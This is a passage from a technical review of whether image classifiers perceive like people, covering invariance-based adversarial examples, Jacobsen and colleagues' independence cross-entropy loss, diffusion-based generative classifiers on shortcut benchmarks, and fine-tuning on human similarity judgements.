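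But the simulation covers only the case in which one network is much closer to people than the others. If two networks each agreed with people on 99% of pictures but made their mistakes on different ones, each would agree with people on about half of the pictures the two networks disagree on. The near-chance scores therefore show that none of the four networks is much more humanlike than the rest, but they don't show how closely the four match people in general. They do show that confident mistakes are easy to find, since the planned eight searches per combination supplied 991 of the 1,008 pictures.

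The general gap between networks and people is better measured with networks that weren't used to make the pictures. Each of the four networks agreed with people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time on pictures that divided two of the others. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 further robust networks on all the pictures. These agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Much, but not all, of the disagreement was therefore specific to the networks that the search had targeted.

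The gap of 14 percentage points may still be larger than it would be for pictures chosen without regard to any network. The search chose pictures that divide robust networks, and the 17 other networks had similar training and often a similar design. The search can't be run on a person, so no pictures were chosen to divide people. The main experiments show that robustness isn't enough to make a network agree with people, but they can't show whether adversarial training improves agreement, because they included no standard networks. Golan and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 suggest that it does.

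### Similar features, different boundaries

A robust network can use many of the same features as people and still weigh them differently. Suppose a person and a network both answer "cat" when their score is positive:

person's score = 2 × shape + texture,

network's score = shape + 2 × texture.

A researcher changes a picture in the direction that affects the network most, raising texture twice as much as shape. A step of length 1 raises the network's score by about 2.24 and the person's by about 1.79, so changes designed for the network also work well on the person, as in the experiments that steered or helped human observers. But a search for disagreements looks for pictures like one with a cat's shape (1) and another animal's texture (−1), which gets a score of 1 from the person and −1 from the network.

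The findings about a robust network's internal features don't conflict with its errors on altered digits, for a similar reason. Engstrom and colleagues matched all 2,048 activations in a layer, while Tramèr and colleagues checked only the class the network chose. A layer can record a new stroke in a digit even if the final step gives the stroke too little weight to change the answer.

The size of the training limit also matters. On MNIST, a limit of 0.4 allows changes that turn one digit into another, so training rewards the network for ignoring what people see. On ImageNet, a limit of 4 brightness levels is much too small to turn a lion into a race car. Training then mostly doesn't determine how the network responds to larger changes, and the network may place the boundary between the two classes somewhere people wouldn't. All the networks in the 2026 study were trained with L∞ limits, which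 had been less effective than L2 limits at producing changes that steer people. Networks trained with L2 limits might therefore agree with people more often on pictures like these.

More robustness of the same kind may not bring a network closer to what people see. Among the 17 further networks, none of accuracy under attack, accuracy on ordinary photographs and number of weights correlated significantly with agreement with people (rank correlations from −0.31 to 0.15). A sample of 17 could have missed a moderate correlation, but a network's rank on a robustness leaderboard is clearly a poor substitute for measuring its agreement with people directly.

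## Why does ordinary training produce these invariances, and do other objectives remove them?

Adversarial training changes the pictures a network learns from but usually keeps the same loss, cross-entropy. Jacobsen and colleagues argue that this loss is a major reason for excessive invariance, because a network can minimise it using a single cue.

### When one cue is enough

The argument uses mutual information, I(a; b), which measures how much knowing a reduces uncertainty about b on average. With ten equally common digits, the uncertainty about the label is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, so no feature can contain more information than that about the label. Training with cross-entropy raises a lower bound on I(y; z_s), the information that the logits z_s contain about the label y.

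Suppose someone adds one white pixel to every training picture, and its position reveals the digit. A network that uses only this pixel has all 3.3 bits of information about the label in its logits, so learning the digit's shape cannot add any. Training also provides less signal to learn more as the network becomes confident in the correct class, because the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to that class's logit is the class's probability minus 1. At a probability of 0.999, the gradient is only −0.001.

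In an invertible network, the shape has to remain somewhere. The logits and the nuisance variables z_n together determine the picture x, so the chain rule of mutual information splits the total in two ways. Starting from the logits,

I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s),

where the last term is what z_n adds about the label for someone who already knows z_s. Starting from the nuisance variables instead,

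The information that an image x carries about its class y can be split as I(y; x) = I(y; z_n) + I(y; z_s | z_n), where z_s is the logits and z_n is the part of the representation that the classifier ignores. In the example, the logits contain 3.3 bits about the class from the pixel, and z_n adds nothing to them. But z_n may contain the whole shape, and therefore the same 3.3 bits. If the pixel is then removed, all the remaining information about the class is in z_n.

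This explains why a network may learn only one cue, but not which one. A network that learned only the shape would reach the same loss.

### Taking the label out of the nuisance variables

The data fix the total I(y; x), so reducing I(y; z_n) must increase I(y; z_s | z_n). Jacobsen and colleagues' independence cross-entropy loss does this with a second classifier, which tries to read the label from the nuisance variables. Let p(y | z_s) be the probability that the network gives the correct label, and q(y | z_n) the probability that the second classifier gives it. For each picture, the loss is

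−log p(y | z_s) + log q(y | z_n).

Training adjusts the second classifier's weights to raise this loss and the network's weights to lower it. The network therefore learns to classify from the logits while making the nuisance variables useless to the second classifier. Another term pushes the nuisance variables toward independent bell-curve distributions, which makes training more stable.

When the researchers repeated metameric sampling on handwritten digits, changing the nuisance variables altered only the style of the handwriting and no longer turned one digit into another. Accuracy did not drop. The test error was 0.38%, compared with 0.39% for cross-entropy.

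Another measurement by Jacobsen and colleagues suggests that they have not fixed the problem, although they conclude that they have. A separate classifier trained on the nuisance variables misclassified 27.70% of test digits, up from 0.34% under cross-entropy, but guessing would misclassify about 90%. By Fano's inequality, which converts an error rate into a minimum amount of information, the nuisance variables still contained at least 1.6 of the 3.3 bits needed to identify a digit.

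### What the theorem assumes

Jacobsen and colleagues also prove that the logits keep all the available information about the label when the test pictures change, under three assumptions:

- On the training distribution, the nuisance variables contain no information about the label, so I(y; z_n) = 0.
- The change does not make the nuisance variables more informative about the label.
- On the changed pictures, I(y; z_s | z_n) ≤ I(y; z_s), so knowing the nuisance variables does not make the logits more informative.

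The first two assumptions make I(y; z_n) zero on the changed pictures as well. The chain rule and the third assumption then give I(y; x) = I(y; z_s | z_n) ≤ I(y; z_s), and the logits cannot contain more information than the picture they come from. (The printed theorem compares the logits with the original pictures, but the proof compares them with the changed ones. The two agree if the change leaves the label equally easy to determine.)

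The first assumption is strong, and the 72% accuracy shows that training did not achieve it. The second is also strong, because someone searching for invariant images can make a previously irrelevant feature identify the object. The third excludes labels that depend on the logits and nuisance variables in combination. For example, if the label is whether two squares have the same colour, and the logits record one square's colour while the nuisance variables record the other's, neither provides any information about the label alone, but together they determine it.

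Even if all three hold, the theorem concerns the information in the logits, not the network's answer. The logits could contain information about both the white pixel and the shape, and the pixel could still affect the answer more than the shape does.

### Removing a planted cue

To test the loss, the researchers added cues to MNIST. In one version, the position of a single pixel indicated the class during training, and the test images did not contain that pixel. In the other, each class had its own type of background texture during training, and the test images paired digits and textures at random.

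| Planted cue | Network and loss | Error with the cue intact | Error after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | ResNet, cross-entropy | 0.00% | 73.80% |
| Pixel | Invertible, cross-entropy | 0.00% | 57.09% |
| Pixel | Invertible, independence cross-entropy | 0.02% | 34.73% |
| Texture | ResNet, cross-entropy | 0.00% | 87.83% |
| Texture | Invertible, cross-entropy | 0.18% | 73.71% |
| Texture | Invertible, independence cross-entropy | 0.53% | 59.99% |

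The first row shows a striking failure, since removing one pixel leaves the digit legible. The new loss helps, but the paper's headline improvements of about 38 and 28 percentage points are measured against a ResNet. Within the same network design, the improvements are 22 and 14 points. The network still misclassifies 60% of the textured digits, so it relies heavily on the texture, or at least cannot classify the digits well without it. Jacobsen and colleagues tested the loss only on versions of MNIST, so its effect on photographs is unknown.

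### Classifiers that model the whole picture

A generative classifier takes a different approach. It learns p(x | y), the probability of each picture within each class, and chooses

ŷ = the class y with the highest p(x | y) p(y),

where p(y) is how common the class is. An ordinary classifier, which researchers call discriminative in this context, learns p(y | x) directly. The probability of a picture depends on all of its pixels, so a generative classifier cannot finish learning after finding one cue.

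Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, built such classifiers from diffusion models. A diffusion model doesn't give p(x | y) directly, so they estimate which class fits best:

1. Add random noise to the picture.
2. For each class, have the model predict the noise on the assumption that the picture belongs to that class.
3. Repeat with 100 or more different samples of noise and average the squared errors.
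4. Choose the class with the smallest average error.

They compared this method with ResNets on four sets of images, and a similar method with a transformer on one set of texts, training every model from scratch. Each benchmark has an ordinary test and a harder one, in which a cue from training stops working. In CelebA, for example, the task is to recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people in the training photographs are men. Its harder score is the accuracy on the group the classifier handles worst. For Camelyon, a set of tissue slides, the harder score is the accuracy on slides from a new hospital. "Best remedy" is the highest score among three existing methods for countering shortcuts.

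| Benchmark | Ordinary training, ordinary test | Generative, ordinary test | Ordinary training, harder test | Best remedy, harder test | Generative, harder test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds and backgrounds) | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon (tissue slides) | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
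| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The generative classifiers scored best on every harder test. The gain was large on Waterbirds and Camelyon, but on CelebA it was only half a point over a method that simply rebalances the classes. On CivilComments, the generative classifier gained 3 points over the best remedy but lost about 11 points on the ordinary test.

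### Why the generative objective helps, and when it should not

The diffusion models had 395 million weights, against 26 million for a ResNet-50, but larger ResNets did no better. The gradients on CivilComments are more direct evidence for the cross-entropy account. On comments where the shortcut worked, the ordinary classifier's gradient quickly vanished, while the generative classifier's rose slightly throughout training.

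Li and colleagues also studied a simple two-class problem, which shows what a generative classifier prefers. Label the classes y = +1 and y = −1. A core feature equals y plus bell-shaped noise with standard deviation σ, and a shortcut equals y 90% of the time and −y otherwise. Linear discriminant analysis, a classic generative method, fits a bell curve to each class. When the features are independent within each class, it weights each one by

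(difference between the class means) / (variance within a class).

If σ = 0.15, the core feature's weight is 2 / 0.15², or about 89. The shortcut has class means of ±0.8 and a variance of 0.36, so its weight is 1.6 / 0.36, or about 4.4, which is 5% of the core feature's weight. If σ = 0.6, the core feature's weight falls to 5.6, and the shortcut gets 80% as much. In the paper's simulations, which add about a thousand irrelevant features, the generative method beat logistic regression on the harder test at σ = 0.15 but lost to it on both tests at σ = 0.6.

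The method gives the most weight to features that predict the label most consistently, whether or not they define the class. A shortcut that is always right has zero variance, so the formula gives it unlimited weight. By this reasoning, a generative classifier might handle the missing pixel in Jacobsen and colleagues' experiment, because a missing pixel is equally unlikely under every class, but the wrong background texture would still mislead it.

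### Generative classifiers and shape

In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) turned three ready-made text-to-image models into classifiers by describing each class in a prompt. On cue-conflict images, Imagen had a shape bias of 99%, Stable Diffusion 93% and Parti 92%, compared with 96% for people. All three models were much worse than people at recognising rotated pictures, and Imagen also did badly on pictures that kept only fine detail.

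The generative objective may not cause the high shape bias. CLIP, which is not generative, had a shape bias of 57% when the researchers averaged over 80 prompts but 80% with the single prompt they used for the generative models. A ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 21% to 78% when they added diffusion-style noise to its pictures in both training and testing, although its accuracy on distorted pictures fell from 56% to 43%.

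Imagen's low resolution may also have raised its score. When Wolff and colleagues shrank CLIP's test pictures to Imagen's 64 by 64 pixels and enlarged them again, CLIP's shape bias rose from 0.60 to 0.91. Its errors also became more like people's, with agreement about which pictures are hard rising from 0.28 to 0.35 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), above Imagen's 0.31. Resizing explains the other two models' scores less well, since Jaini and colleagues tested Parti at 256 by 256 pixels and Stable Diffusion at 512 by 512.

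A fairer comparison varies the objective and nothing else. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, did this with joint energy-based models, which use the same logits f_k(x), one for each class k, in two ways. The softmax turns them into class probabilities as usual, and their exponentials also give the probability of the picture itself:

p(x) = Σₖ exp(f_k(x)) / Z,

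where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities of all pictures add up to one. A number α sets the mix, from pure classification at α = 0 to pure modelling of pictures at α = 1. Shape bias rose steadily with α, to nearly 0.7 in the best mixed models. This is good evidence that the objective itself matters, though it leaves a clear gap to people's 0.96.

Chang Ortega and colleagues emphasise instead that a mixed model, with α between 0.3 and 0.8, was the best match to people in all six of their comparisons, which included judgements of similarity and of which parts of a picture are informative. That pattern alone is weak evidence, because if the scores for the 11 values of α were independent and random, all six best matches would be mixed models about 30% of the time. Li and colleagues found no benefit from adding a p(x) objective to an ordinary text classifier (35.4% on the harder test,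 against 35.7% without it).

### How little the label counts

Modelling the whole picture does not force a generative classifier to use all of it. Its choice between two equally common classes depends only on

log p(x | goose) − log p(x | terrier),

so any detail that the model finds equally probable in both classes cancels out. Invariant images therefore still exist, and the model may still treat a visible change as irrelevant to the class.

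*Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2019) shows that the generative training objective hardly rewards a model for separating the classes, whereas cross-entropy rewards only predicting the label. The paper's model needed roughly 10,000 bits to describe a CIFAR-10 picture, and knowing which of the ten classes the picture belongs to can save at most 3.3 bits. A model trained with the generative objective alone classified only 56.8% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Adding a separate classification loss raised accuracy to 83.2%.

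Fetaya and colleagues then blended pairs of pictures from different classes, much as Balasubramanian and colleagues did along their straight paths. A model that had learned what real pictures look like should assign the blends low probability. The model did so on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it rated the blends slightly more probable, on average, than real photographs. When they put MNIST digits on CIFAR-10 backgrounds, the model still classified 98% correctly but again failed to rate the blends as improbable. The failure evidently comes from the amount of detail unrelated to the label. They also prove that even a nearly perfect generative model can make confident errors within a small step of about half the inputs it classifies correctly.

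These models were much weaker than today's diffusion models, so the accuracy figures are out of date. But the share of the objective that depends on the label is small because of the data, so a better model does not change it.

Generative classifiers are also slow. With 100 noise samples per class, a task with 1,000 classes would take 100,000 passes through the network for each picture, while an ordinary classifier needs one. Li and colleagues say the method currently takes too much computation to be practical.

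### Training on human judgements

Another option is to train a network on what people perceive. In a common version, people see three pictures and pick the odd one out, and the network learns to make the same choices. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) introduces AligNet, which fine-tunes existing networks on a large set of such human-like choices. In one test, the fine-tuned networks agreed with people's majority choice more often than individual people agreed with one another (89.21%). The majority choice is easier to match than one person's because it averages out individual quirks. These tests use photographs, which rarely differ in ways that matter to people while producing the same activations.

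Applying a linear transformation to a network's features cannot remove the network's invariances. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) describes gLocal, which uses such a transformation to make features fit human similarity judgements better. If two pictures x and x′ have the same features, f(x) = f(x′), then W f(x) = W f(x′) for any matrix W. The transformation therefore cannot restore a difference that the network has discarded, though it can enlarge a small one that remains in the features.

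In *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations*, Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer, without human judgements, to work out thousands of hidden rules, such as "small animals", from a few examples each. The transformer received each picture as a learned linear projection of the features from a fixed encoder. For all four encoders they tried, the projected features predicted people's odd-one-out choices better than the original features did. The same limit applies here, because the researchers evaluated the projected features with existing behavioural and brain-imaging datasets, not with generated invariant images.

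Two papers do use generated images. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) creates digits near the boundaries between a classifier's classes, collects people's answers and fine-tunes classifiers on them. The classifiers became more accurate on these digits, and their uncertainty matched people's more closely. But people disagree about these digits, so the digits are not invariance-based adversarial examples.

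*On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) trains a convolutional network on invariance-based examples. It reports fairly high robustness to both invariance-based and perturbation-based examples when the network learns from both at the same time, and recommends against training on one kind after the other. The paper also finds that the algorithm from earlier work often gave the altered images the wrong labels, so it uses human labels.

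That requirement makes the method hard to extend to metamers generated from noise. People usually see no object in metamers from late layers, so there is no new class to label them with. A network could learn to answer "none of these" for such images, but it might do so by detecting traces of one search procedure, and a different search could still find metamers that it assigns to an object class.
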